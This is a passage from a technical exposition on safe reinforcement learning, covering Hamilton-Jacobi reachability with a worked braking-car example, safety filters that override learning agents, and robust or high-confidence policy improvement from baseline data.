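- *maxₐ min_w* means that the controller chooses the action that keeps this rate as high as possible, given that the disturbance responds with whatever lowers it most. The resulting rate is the *Hamiltonian*.
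- *∂V/∂t* accounts for the time left. With more time to go, there is more opportunity for something to go wrong.
- *V(s, T) = l(s)* is the starting point. When no time is left, the safety value is simply the margin, and the computation works backwards from there.

Since the smaller of the two expressions in the braces is zero, neither can be negative. If V is less than l, the worst moment is still to come, and V stays constant along the trajectory if both sides act optimally. If V equals l, the worst moment is now. Over a long enough horizon, V stops changing with t inside the safe set, so ∂V/∂t is zero there. Ganai and colleagues write the same relation with the signs reversed, so that positive values mean danger.

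In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues solved a closely related equation, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, where H is the Hamiltonian. The zero prevents V from rising as the computation moves back in time, so a collision counts even if the system has left the failure set by the end. In their proof, the opponent can freeze the motion once the system is inside the failure set.

V is continuous but often has creases, where it has no gradient. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on either side, V has a crease along the centre line, where the better side switches. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity solution*, a generalised solution that can have creases but is still unique.

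The designer can require the system to reach a safe region as well as avoid failure. A trajectory's score at each moment is then the smaller of its depth inside the safe region and its smallest margin to failure so far, and its overall score is the highest of these over time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) develops a version of this computation for nonlinear systems with competing inputs. Earlier approaches handled only linear systems or had numerical problems. For a fixed fallback policy π, the designer replaces the maximum over a with the action π(s).

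### The braking car in full

Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed towards it in metres per second. The controller chooses a braking deceleration b between 0 and 5 m/s². Wind, slope and worn tyres together add a disturbance w between −1 and 1 m/s². The rates of change are

ḋ = −v and v̇ = −b + w

and the margin is l = d. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, the car loses 5 − 1 = 4 m/s of speed per second, so it travels v²/(2 × 4) = v²/8 metres before it stops. The car is closest to the wall at the moment it stops, which suggests

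V(d, v) = d − v²/8

To check this against the equation, note that V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and changes at the rate −v/4 with speed. Hence

∇V·f = 1 × (−v) + (−v/4)(−b + w) = −v + (v/4)(b − w)

The controller makes this as large as possible with b = 5, and the disturbance makes it as small as possible with w = 1, which gives −v + (v/4) × 4 = 0. The other expression in the braces, l − V = v²/8, is never negative, so the smaller of the two is zero, as the equation requires. It doesn't matter which one chooses first, the controller or the disturbance, because b and w enter as separate terms. Once the car has stopped, the brakes can hold it because the maximum b of 5 is greater than the maximum w of 1.

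The calculation also gives the safest policy, which is full braking at any speed above zero. A safety filter can use both V and this policy while the agent acts.

The recoverable set consists of the states with d greater than v²/8. At 8 m/s the car needs 8 metres to stop. Without the disturbance it would decelerate at 5 m/s² and need 64/10 = 6.4 metres, so allowing for the disturbance adds 1.6 metres. If the fallback braked at only 3 m/s², the worst-case net deceleration would be 2 m/s², and the car would need 64/4 = 16 metres to stop from the same speed.

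Suppose the designer forgot the disturbance and used d − v²/10 as the safety value. With b = 5 and w = 1, the rate ∇V·f would be −v + (v/5) × 4 = −v/5. The value therefore falls even under full braking, by a total of 1.6 metres during a stop from 8 m/s. A car moving at that speed 7 metres from the wall can crash even though its calculated margin is 0.6 metres.

An overcautious formula such as d − v²/6 also fails the equation, because both expressions in the braces are positive for a moving car. Full braking always keeps the formula's value from falling, so every state in which the value is positive is still safe. However, the formula requires a distance of 10.7 metres at 8 m/s, where 8 metres would be enough.

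The computation reaches V step by step. With τ seconds left, where τ is at most the stopping time v/4, the value is d − vτ + 2τ². For a car moving at 8 m/s, 7 metres from the wall, the value is 7 metres with no time left, 3.5 with half a second, 1 with one second, −0.5 with one and a half, and −1 with two. Beyond two seconds it no longer changes, because the car would have stopped. Ending the computation at one second would wrongly label this state safe, which is the same mistake as stopping the grid procedure after the first pass.

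### What a grid costs

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's. Usually a computer stores V at the points of a grid and updates every point repeatedly, working backwards in time. Because V is continuous, the computer can locate the edge of the safe set between grid points. If V is 0.3 at one point and −0.1 at the next, a straight line between them crosses zero three-quarters of the way along. Mitchell and colleagues contrast this with an older method that computes the shortest time to reach the failure set. That time can jump at the edge of the safe set, so accuracy there requires a finer grid, and halving the grid spacing in three dimensions makes the computation take at least eight times as long.

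The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two state variables require 10,000 points, three variables require a million, and six require a trillion. At 8 bytes per point, a three-dimensional grid takes 8 megabytes and a six-dimensional one takes 8 terabytes. Adding memory helps little, since a thousand times as much allows only one and a half more dimensions.

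In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with systems of one to three dimensions, while four or five were slow but feasible. Nearly two decades later, Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions. A drone's position and velocity in three-dimensional space already take up six, so a model that also includes its tilt exceeds that limit.

The grid also introduces errors, which may place the computed boundary inside or outside the true one. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) compared grid results with exact solutions in two and three dimensions, including sets with sharp corners. Such tests support the method, but they don't bound the error in a new problem. In 2005, some schemes from viability theory guaranteed on which side of the true boundary the computed one would lie, but Mitchell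 and colleagues noted that their own method did not.

Backward computation can also amplify errors. If a system's trajectories draw together by a factor of about 2.7 every second, they move apart at the same rate when time runs backwards, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 1.5 metres in five seconds. According to Mitchell's comparison of forward and backward methods, strongly contracting systems, which are the easiest to simulate forwards, are the most likely to have this problem.

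If the designer can prove that the computed V is within ε of the true V at every state, then every state with a computed value above ε is safe. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to a learned approximation of V, for a system with the same type of dynamics as the car.

### Splitting a large system into smaller ones

Some systems split into parts that a computer can handle separately, and these parts may share some variables or controls. If a six-dimensional system splits into two three-dimensional ones, the computer needs two million cells instead of a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports that this approach gave the first exact reachable sets for many systems. Its examples include a six-dimensional and a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor. "Exact" here means that the splitting adds no error, although the grid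 for each part still does.

When a system cannot be split exactly into smaller subsystems, the designer can drop a state variable and treat it as an additional disturbance. This never marks an unsafe state as safe, because the worst case over all values of the dropped variable includes its real value. But it can mark so many safe states as unsafe that the result is useless. Suppose the designer drops the car's speed and allows it to be anything from 0 to 20 m/s. Over a two-second horizon, every state within 40 metres of the wall then counts as unsafe, even for a car moving at 1 m/s that could stop within 13 centimetres. Over an unlimited horizon, every state counts as unsafe.

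Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, enclose the unsafe set by computing projections of it in fewer dimensions. Every unsafe state falls inside all of the projections, so a state that falls outside even one of them is safe. Hollows in the unsafe set that don't appear in any projection are treated as unsafe, which again errs towards caution.

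For linear systems, the Hopf formula, another method in the overview, avoids the grid. It gives the value at one chosen state and time as the solution of an optimisation problem, so there is no need to compute the values at all the other states first.

A designer can also split a task into stages and compute the last stage first. Suppose a drone has to visit a charging pad and then land, both before a deadline. The computer first finds the states and times from which the drone can still land. It then finds the states and times from which the drone can reach the pad with a landing still possible. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, prove that this two-stage computation is exact even against a worst-case disturbance, provided that waiting never makes the rest of the task easier. The condition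 holds for the drone because waiting leaves it less time to land. It can fail if the drone has to obey stricter rules after reaching the pad than before, and the paper gives a counterexample for that case.

### Enclosing everything the fallback could do

With a fixed fallback, the designer can run the model forwards and enclose all possible future states in simple shapes such as boxes, ellipsoids or polytopes. The starting state is recoverable if the enclosures avoid the failure set until one lies entirely inside the safe region. An enclosure that is too large can cause a false alarm, but it can't cause a collision to be missed because it still contains every possible state.

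For example, suppose the car starts 9 metres from the wall at 8 m/s, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². With the disturbance, its deceleration is between 4 and 6 m/s², so it stops between 1 and 3.7 metres from the wall. A crude analysis might use one-second steps and assume that the car travels throughout each step at the highest speed possible at the start of that step. This gives 8 metres for the first second and 4 for the next, or 12 in total, so the analysis can't rule out a crash. With steps of a tenth of a second, the total is 8.4 metres, which correctly shows that the state is safe. Both step sizes overestimate the distance travelled, so neither could lead the designer to accept a dangerous state.

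These forward methods scale to many more dimensions than grids do. Mitchell cites forward results for systems with hundreds of dimensions, when grid-based methods had not gone much beyond four. Their theory often assumes linear dynamics, though most have extensions to nonlinear systems. The simple shapes they use also fit some reachable sets badly, such as those with a hollow, whereas a grid can represent a set of any shape. A forward enclosure also applies only to the fallback used to compute it, so it does not show whether a better fallback would keep the system safe.

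Designers can also propagate simple shapes backwards in time. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) does this for linear systems with disturbances, using computation that grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. To be safe, a designer who starts from the failure set needs an *outer* approximation, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, while one who starts from the safe region needs an *inner* approximation, which contains only states that can reach it. The paper provides both for targets that the system may enter at any time within an interval.

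### The correction of 2026

Determining the safe set from the sign of V relies on a *level-set theorem*. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, July 2026) shows that the theorem in the 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin lacks a necessary condition, and that a 2015 theorem by Fisac, Chen, Tomlin and Sastry on reaching a target contains a different error. Fisac and Tomlin also co-wrote the correction.

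The 2005 theorem is missing a *convexity* condition, which requires that if the disturbance can push the system in two ways, it can also produce every mixture of the two. The counterexample amounts to a boat moving forward at a speed of 1 towards a thin post straight ahead. The boat can steer sideways at up to 1, and a disturbance pushes it left or right at exactly 1. The controller can hold its course until the pushes have moved the boat slightly off the centre line, then steer at full speed in the same direction. From then on the disturbance can at best cancel the steering, so the boat misses the post. But the disturbance can make the miss arbitrarily small by switching sides quickly. V is therefore zero, and the 2005 theorem classes the state as unsafe although the boat never hits the post. If the disturbance could also push at any speed in between, it could cancel the steering exactly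 and the boat would hit.

In this example the error is harmless because it adds a safe state to the unsafe set. When the task is to avoid an obstacle, a positive V guarantees safety by the definition of V, even without convexity.

The 2015 error can be dangerous. Suppose the goal is now for the boat to touch the post, and the disturbance may push at any speed up to 1. The disturbance can respond to the boat's steering in the first instant by pushing in the same direction at full strength for the rest of the trip. The boat can cancel the push from then on, but it can't undo the first tiny deviation. It can get arbitrarily close to the post but never touch it. V is again zero, so this counts as success under the 2015 theorem. If the target were a safe region, the designer would believe that the system could reach it when it couldn't.

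Hirsch and colleagues replace these results with one theorem for all the usual games with a time limit, whether the task is to avoid an obstacle, reach a target or do both. The theorem requires obstacles to include their boundary and targets to exclude it. The controller can then win exactly where V is greater than zero, and the disturbance can win wherever V is zero or less. They add that practitioners need not be immediately concerned, because both counterexamples involve only states where V is exactly zero, and requiring a small positive margin avoids them.

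The braking car meets the conditions. Its disturbance can take any value between −1 and 1 and adds to the deceleration, so the convexity condition holds. The failure set includes the surface of the wall. At 8 m/s and exactly 8 metres from the wall, V is zero, and in the worst case the car stops touching the wall, which counts as a failure.

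## Supervising the learning agent while it acts

With V computed in advance, a program can check every action the agent proposes before the car carries it out. This program is the safety filter, and in each control period it takes four steps:

1. Read the current state s and the action a that the agent proposes.
2. Predict the next state f(s, a, w) for every disturbance w within the bound, and find the worst of these states, which is the one with the lowest V.
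3. If the worst state is recoverable, pass the action to the car.
4. If it is not, send the fallback policy's action instead.

Fisac and colleagues want a safety system to work with any learning algorithm, interfere as little as possible and return control to the agent as soon as it can.

### Two steps of the braking car

Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds, and the car can now accelerate at up to 3 m/s² as well as brake at up to 5 m/s². Its safety value is still d − v²/8, because accelerating never helps it stop.

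The car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, so V is 2 metres. The agent proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², and the worst disturbance adds 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car has travelled 0.82 metres and reached 8.4 m/s, so V is 9.18 − 8.4²/8 = 0.36 metres. The filter allows the action. In the next period the agent proposes the same acceleration.

| Present state | V now | Action | Worst next state | V there |
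|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 8 m/s | 2 m | accelerate at 3 m/s² | 9.18 m, 8.4 m/s | 0.36 m |
| 9.18 m, 8.4 m/s | 0.36 m | accelerate at 3 m/s² | 8.32 m, 8.8 m/s | −1.36 m |
| 9.18 m, 8.4 m/s | 0.36 m | brake at 5 m/s² | 8.36 m, 8 m/s | 0.36 m |

The filter refuses the second acceleration and brakes, which keeps V at 0.36 metres even under the worst disturbance.

A filter that checked only the present state would let the car accelerate here, because V is positive at 9.18 metres and 8.4 m/s. By the next check V could be −1.36 metres, and the car could then hit the wall at 3.3 m/s despite full braking. The simpler check is enough only in continuous time, where the state can't jump over the boundary of the safe set.

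The designer could keep the simpler check and have the filter brake whenever V is below a fixed positive threshold. At speed v, accelerating can lower V by up to 0.2v + 0.04 metres in one period. The threshold must be at least as large as the largest possible drop, which is about 4 metres for a car that can reach 20 m/s. The filter would then brake in the example's starting state, where accelerating is safe.

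### Four kinds of filter

Fisac and colleagues use *switching at the boundary*, which lets the agent's action through wherever V is positive and replaces it with the safest action everywhere else. The designer has to compute V and the safest policy for the whole state space beforehand, but the filter then only has to look up one value per period. In discrete time, the rule needs the threshold or the check on the next state.

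*Correcting the action as little as possible* means replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as an optimisation problem:

φ(s, a) = the action ã in A_safe(s) that minimises ‖ã − a‖²

Here φ is the filter and A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. They assume that this set is convex, so exactly one safe action is closest. The filter needs a formula for the safe actions in each state and solves a small optimisation problem in each period. The formula often comes from a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of a known safe set, so the filter slows the system gradually.

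In the second step of the car example, this filter would brake at about 3.3 m/s² instead of 5, which is just enough to keep V from going negative. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that such a correction would be sufficient in principle, but they prefer the safest action because it raises V the most, which helps if the model is wrong. If the disturbance during that period is 1.5 m/s² when the designer assumed at most 1, full braking still leaves V at 0.26 metres, while the smallest correction leaves it at −0.10.

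In Bastani's model predictive shielding, the filter *simulates the fallback* from the predicted next state, so it doesn't need V. After the first acceleration, the simulated car brakes for 21 periods and stops 0.36 metres from the wall. After the second, it hits the wall. The filter therefore makes the same decisions as before, but it needs a model, a fallback and a safe region, and it has to simulate up to N steps every period. One simulation is enough for the car because the worst disturbance is obvious. In general, the filter has to compute a set that contains all possible outcomes, or sample them and accept a small probability of error.

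Predictive safety filters *plan a backup trajectory* instead of relying on a fixed fallback. In each period, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins with the agent's proposal, or something close to it, and ends in a safe region. It could find the swerve around the narrow obstacle that a filter that can only brake would miss. However, it has to optimise a whole trajectory in every period, which can take a lot of computation. If the search fails, the filter can continue with the last plan it verified.

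*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) combines planning with a fixed fallback. Its filter predicts several steps of the agent's policy and encloses every state the robot could reach under that plan. If the enclosure touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan, and if it can't find a safe adjustment, the robot performs a failsafe manoeuvre. The filter computes the enclosures from recorded trajectories, so the designer doesn't need equations for the robot's motion. However, the method needs a bound on how sharply the robot's response can change from one state to the next, and the number of samples needed to estimate this bound grows quickly with the number of dimensions. It also assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings accurately and can brake to a stop.

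| Kind of filter | What it needs beforehand | What it computes in each period | What replaces an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching at the boundary | V and the safest policy for all states | V at one state | The safest action |
| Smallest correction | A formula for the safe actions | The closest safe action | That action |
| Simulating the fallback | A model, a fallback and a safe region | Up to N steps of the fallback | The fallback's action |
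| Planning a backup | A model and a safe region | A whole trajectory | An action from a verified plan |

### Which action to store

An agent learns from records of what it did, what reward it got and what state came next. With a filter, the recorded action could be the one the agent proposed or the one the car carried out. In the second step of the example, the agent proposed to accelerate, the filter braked, and the car slowed to 8 m/s.

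Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to record a step in which the filter overrides the agent, for example by braking when the agent proposes to accelerate. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the record contains the proposed action, and the agent learns that accelerating in this state slows the car down. This is true only of the car with its filter. If the designer treats the filter as the last stage of the policy, the record contains the executed action, and the agent learns what braking does.

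The algorithm can store either the proposed or the executed action, as long as its other steps are consistent with that choice. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the future return of each action. If the critic is trained on executed actions, which are all safe, its estimates for unsafe actions are unreliable, so the algorithm must also filter the next action before estimating its return. Selim and colleagues store the executed action and use the same records to train a model of the environment. Training that model on proposed actions would result in the wrong dynamics.

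Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both options. For some algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of each state, the individual learning updates are also identical. The options differ for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, because of a problem the researchers call *action aliasing*.

If the filter makes the smallest correction needed, proposals in the second step to accelerate at 3 m/s², to coast or to brake at 2 m/s² all lead to braking at 3.3 m/s². They earn the same reward, so a critic trained on proposed actions rates them equally, and the agent has no reason to move its proposal closer to the safe range. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, the proposals did not reach the safe set in 50 updates, and the filtered action was not the best safe one. When the filter is part of the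 policy, a small change in an unsafe proposal towards or away from the safe set doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. An inaccurate critic may happen to provide a useful slope when it is trained on proposed actions, but nothing similar helps when the filter is part of the policy. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, although with suitable remedies this option matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

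The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the square of the correction. Proposing to accelerate at 3 m/s² then reduces the reward by about 40, since the correction is 6.3 m/s², while proposing to brake at 2 m/s² reduces it by less than 2. The penalty gives the agent a direction in which to improve, but it also changes the agent's objective. If the penalty is heavy, the agent may give up reward to avoid corrections.

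### Whether the best filtered policy is the best safe policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. A filter is perfect if it passes every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set, and replaces every other action with one of these.

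The theorem requires that every training episode start in this set, that rewards be bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter not change over time. There are also some technical conditions on the sets and functions involved. The theorem then makes three claims:

- *Safety:* the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
- *Convergence:* a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter.
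- *Optimality:* if a policy comes within ε of the best possible return with the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The main step in the proof of optimality is short. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it, and it can never obtain an unsafe one. Hence

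max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

The left side is the best that an agent can do with the filter, and the right side is the best that a safe agent can do without one. Since this holds in every state of the safe set, the two problems have the same optimal values, whichever safe action the filter substitutes. For example, if the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking, the agent can still brake at 4 m/s² by proposing that rate.

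An overcautious filter, such as one based on d − v²/6, does not meet the conditions, because it rules out some safe policies, possibly including the best one. With a fixed fallback, the same argument shows only that the best filtered policy is the best among those that never leave the recoverable set. If the fallback can only brake, the agent can't learn to swerve around an obstacle at the last moment, even when that would be safe and faster.

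The theorem also doesn't establish how long learning takes. Markgraf and colleagues similarly say that their own equivalence result offers limited practical guidance because algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In the first task, a small robot car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the second, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. The car's observations had 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so both filters in the test used a fallback policy learned by reinforcement learning.

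One filter simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback and required the car to come almost to a stop. The other used a learned approximation of V and a safety threshold chosen by comparing returns and violations at several values. The comparison methods were a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations but does not rule them out.

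The filter that simulated the fallback had no violations in either task, over five training runs each. The filter with the learned V had some, but fewer than both comparison methods. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the agent with the simulated fallback learned substantially faster and ended with a higher return than any other agent. According to the paper, going faster around the circle brings the car closer to the wall, so the filter saves the agent many useless attempts. The gain was smaller in the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

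These results support the theorem, but zero violations in a simulator is weaker evidence than it sounds. The filter also used simulation to make its predictions, so it presumably had an almost perfect model, which a real robot would not have. The count also covers only the training of the task policies, which was limited to 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task. It excludes any crashes during the safety policy's own 2 million training steps.

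### Agents that come to depend on the filter

The optimality claim applies to the policy and filter together, and the policy may be useless on its own. Suppose the car's agent proposes full acceleration in every state. The filter brakes at the last possible moment, so the car reaches a mark in front of the wall about as quickly as it could under any safe policy. Without the filter, the same agent would hit the wall on every drive.

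Such an agent can also drive badly with the filter in place. If the disturbance disappears after the first step of the example, braking raises V by up to 0.2 metres per period. After five periods the filter lets the car accelerate again, then has to brake again, and the cycle repeats. If jerky driving reduces reward, an agent that trains with the filter can learn to avoid it, but not one that runs with the filter only at deployment.

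In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game. Two robots started at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tried to reach the other's line first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. One group of policies trained with a learned safety filter from the beginning. Others trained with penalties, violation budgets or early termination, and some received the same filter afterwards.

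Adding the filter after training raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points. Win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed well below the 76.5% of policies trained with the filter. The policies with the late filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. In another version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to policies trained with early termination lowered their win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and made them no safer, although the unfiltered results varied widely between training runs.

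Wu and colleagues also extend the optimality theorem to two competing players, assuming perfect filters. Their own filter was imperfect, and even the policies trained with it violated a safety rule in 10% of the simulated games between identical roles. Against a human opponent, these policies violated a safety rule in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender.

An agent's dependence on the filter can shrink during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent planned the path of a drifting car, and the filter corrected the path heavily in early episodes but much less in later ones. Training also converged faster than without the filter. A designer who wants the policy to be reasonably safe by itself can add the penalty on corrections, but there is less reason to do so if the filter will always be present. *FAITH*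 (2026) leaves safety out of the reward and lets the agent adapt to the filter's interventions. The theorem assumes that the filter doesn't change, but *FAITH* learns the filter alongside the policy and keeps it fixed only during each policy update. The filter's training data include old unsafe and near-boundary experiences so that it doesn't forget them once the agent starts to behave well.

### Overrides that push a policy off its training data

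Retraining with a filter is not always practical. Many robot policies learn from large collections of human demonstrations recorded without one. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studies *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise step by step into a short sequence of movements like those in the demonstrations. When a person reaches into the workspace, a typical filter pushes the robot arm aside. This keeps the person safe but leaves the arm in a position that the demonstrations never covered, and the policy often can't recover.

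One safety filter changes only how fast the robot moves along its intended path. It first turns the policy's whole sequence of movements into one smooth trajectory. At each check, it takes a short piece of this trajectory, adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, and uses reachability analysis to enclose everywhere the robot and the person could be during that movement and braking. If the check passes, the robot carries out the next piece. If not, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The policy for the real robot receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs stay familiar when the filter slows or stops the robot.

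In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the agent completed 69% of attempts with the path-consistent filter when any contact with a moving robot counted as unsafe, compared with 4% with a filter based on a control barrier function. Under a looser rule that allows gentle contact, the path-consistent filter's success rate was 72%. With the same filter's trajectory planning but no safety interventions, the success rate was 70%, so braking along the path barely changed it.

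On a real robot arm that sorted blocks next to a person, the path-consistent filter succeeded in 80% of 30 trials and the control barrier function in 43%. Without a filter, the robot completed 77% of its trials but violated the safety rule in every one. Plots of the arm's movements support the explanation, showing that the control barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations and the path-consistent filter did not.

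These policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the touchdown results suggest that the problem is not limited to imitation. Braking along the path also works only where stopping is safe, which excludes aircraft and the race-track car. It is best suited to obstacles that move away. If a box permanently blocks the intended path, the robot stops safely in front of it and stays there until the policy proposes another path. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

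## Improving on a baseline policy when the model is uncertain

Robust policy improvement checks whether the agent gets more reward than the policy it replaces, which none of these filters do, and it usually checks this before anyone tries the new policy. The designer has a fixed set of records from the baseline policy, such as a year of drives by a cautious car, and wants to find a better policy using only those records. They contain plenty of evidence about what the baseline does often, but hardly any about the alternatives.

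### Robust Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one probability distribution over next states for each state s and action a. A *robust Markov decision process* has a set P(s, a) of plausible distributions instead. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from the observed frequencies p̂ and admit every distribution p that satisfies

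Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ e(s, a)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and e(s, a) is an error bound. If the records contain N examples of action a in state s, they set

e(s, a) = √( (2/N) ln( |S||A|2^|S| / δ ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distributions then lie in all of the sets at once.

A policy's worst case is its return when an imaginary opponent, whom the literature calls nature, picks the most harmful distribution from each set. The best worst-case return satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

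V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. The full equation can be solved by starting with any V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. The maximum and minimum resemble those in the safety game, but here rewards add up over time, and the next state is still drawn at random from the distribution nature chooses.

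In the earlier driving example, the new policy's crash probability ranges from 1% to 3% across the plausible models. This happens if 2% of the recorded drives ended in a crash and the error bound is 0.02. The bound allows a shift of up to 0.01 between the probabilities of completion and crashing, because each changes by 0.01, for a total of 0.02.

In a problem with 25 states and four actions, with δ at 5%, an error bound this small requires about 125,000 examples of the same action in the same state. With ten examples, the formula gives a bound of 2.2, which rules out no distribution because two distributions can never differ by more than 2.

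### Whether nature chooses separately

The equation lets nature choose the distribution for each state and action independently, and a set of models that allows this is called *rectangular*. Real unknowns are often linked. For example, the wind might blow from the left all day or from the right all day. The car loses 10 points at one bend in a left wind and 10 points at another bend in a right wind, so it can lose only 10 points in a day. A rectangular set allows a left wind at the first bend and a right wind at the second, so the computed loss is 20. This estimate is conservative, as it is in the safety game, which lets the load in the boot change while the car brakes.

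Designers accept this pessimism because it makes the problem tractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the policy with the best worst-case performance can be found in polynomial time if the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. The same holds if they can be chosen separately for each state but are linked across the actions in that state, although the best policy may then need to pick actions at random. For general uncertainty sets, they showed that even finding the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard, and they offered approximations.

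A policy with a high worst-case return may still not beat the baseline. Researchers have tried to establish improvement in three ways: by testing the policy on held-out data, by comparing it with the baseline under each plausible model, and by letting it depart from the baseline only where there are enough data.

### Testing a candidate on held-out data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do without a model of the environment. The user chooses a minimum return ρ₋, for example the baseline's estimated return, and an error probability δ. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it can show to be good enough, and it guarantees that

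Pr( it proposes a policy whose true return is below ρ₋ ) ≤ δ

It uses a fifth of the recorded trajectories to pick a single candidate policy. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's return from the other four fifths, and proposes the candidate only if this bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise the baseline stays in use. Testing two candidates on the same data and keeping whichever passed could double the error probability, and searching over thousands of policies this way would make the test worthless.

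The baseline produced all the trajectories, so the algorithm has to reweight them to estimate what the candidate would earn. It multiplies each trajectory's return by

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

which is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy π divided by their probability under the baseline π_b. This is *importance sampling*. The estimate is correct on average, but it can vary enormously. Suppose the baseline turns left half the time and the candidate always turns left. Over ten steps, one trajectory in 1,024 consists only of left turns, and it receives a weight of 1,024, while all others receive zero. There is then a 42% chance that 900 trajectories contain no usable example.

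Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the lower bound. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. In a test on artificial data with a permitted error rate of 5%, it made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it required far more evidence than necessary. A t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the spread of the average, need fewer trajectories, but their error rates can exceed the permitted rate δ.

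In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the algorithm with the concentration inequality found a safe improvement from 900 trajectories. Cross-validation, which kept the candidate from fitting the training data too closely, reduced this to 400. In an incremental version that gathers new data with each improved policy, the bootstrap needed as few as 50 trajectories. The incremental algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car, and never in a small grid world or in a simulation of online advertising based on a large company's data. But the advertising experiment had only ten trials, and a method that erred in 5% of trials would make no errors in ten trials 60% of the time.

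The guarantee also assumes that the environment does not change. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if it does, so a policy that passed the test using summer data may perform worse than the baseline in winter.

### Comparing both policies under the same model

Petrik and colleagues object that such a test accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. They prefer to keep the baseline in some states and replace it in others. They also found that the usual way of comparing worst cases rejects policies that are certain to be better than the baseline.

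Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the two policies act identically in the second, which nobody understands well.

| | Baseline earns | New policy earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 10 | 11 to 13 | +1 to +3 |
| Second situation | 0 to 10 | the same as the baseline | 0 |
| Average | 5 to 10 | 5.5 to 11.5 | +0.5 to +1.5 |

The usual test compares the new policy's worst-case average reward, 5.5, with the baseline's best-case average, 10, and rejects the new policy. But the 5.5 is correct only if the second situation gives a reward of 0, and the 10 only if it gives a reward of 10, so the two averages can't both be correct. The same test would reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because its worst-case average, 5, is less than 10. If the designer instead subtracts the baseline's average from the new policy's under each model and takes the smallest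 difference, the unknown reward cancels out and the new policy passes with an improvement of 0.5.

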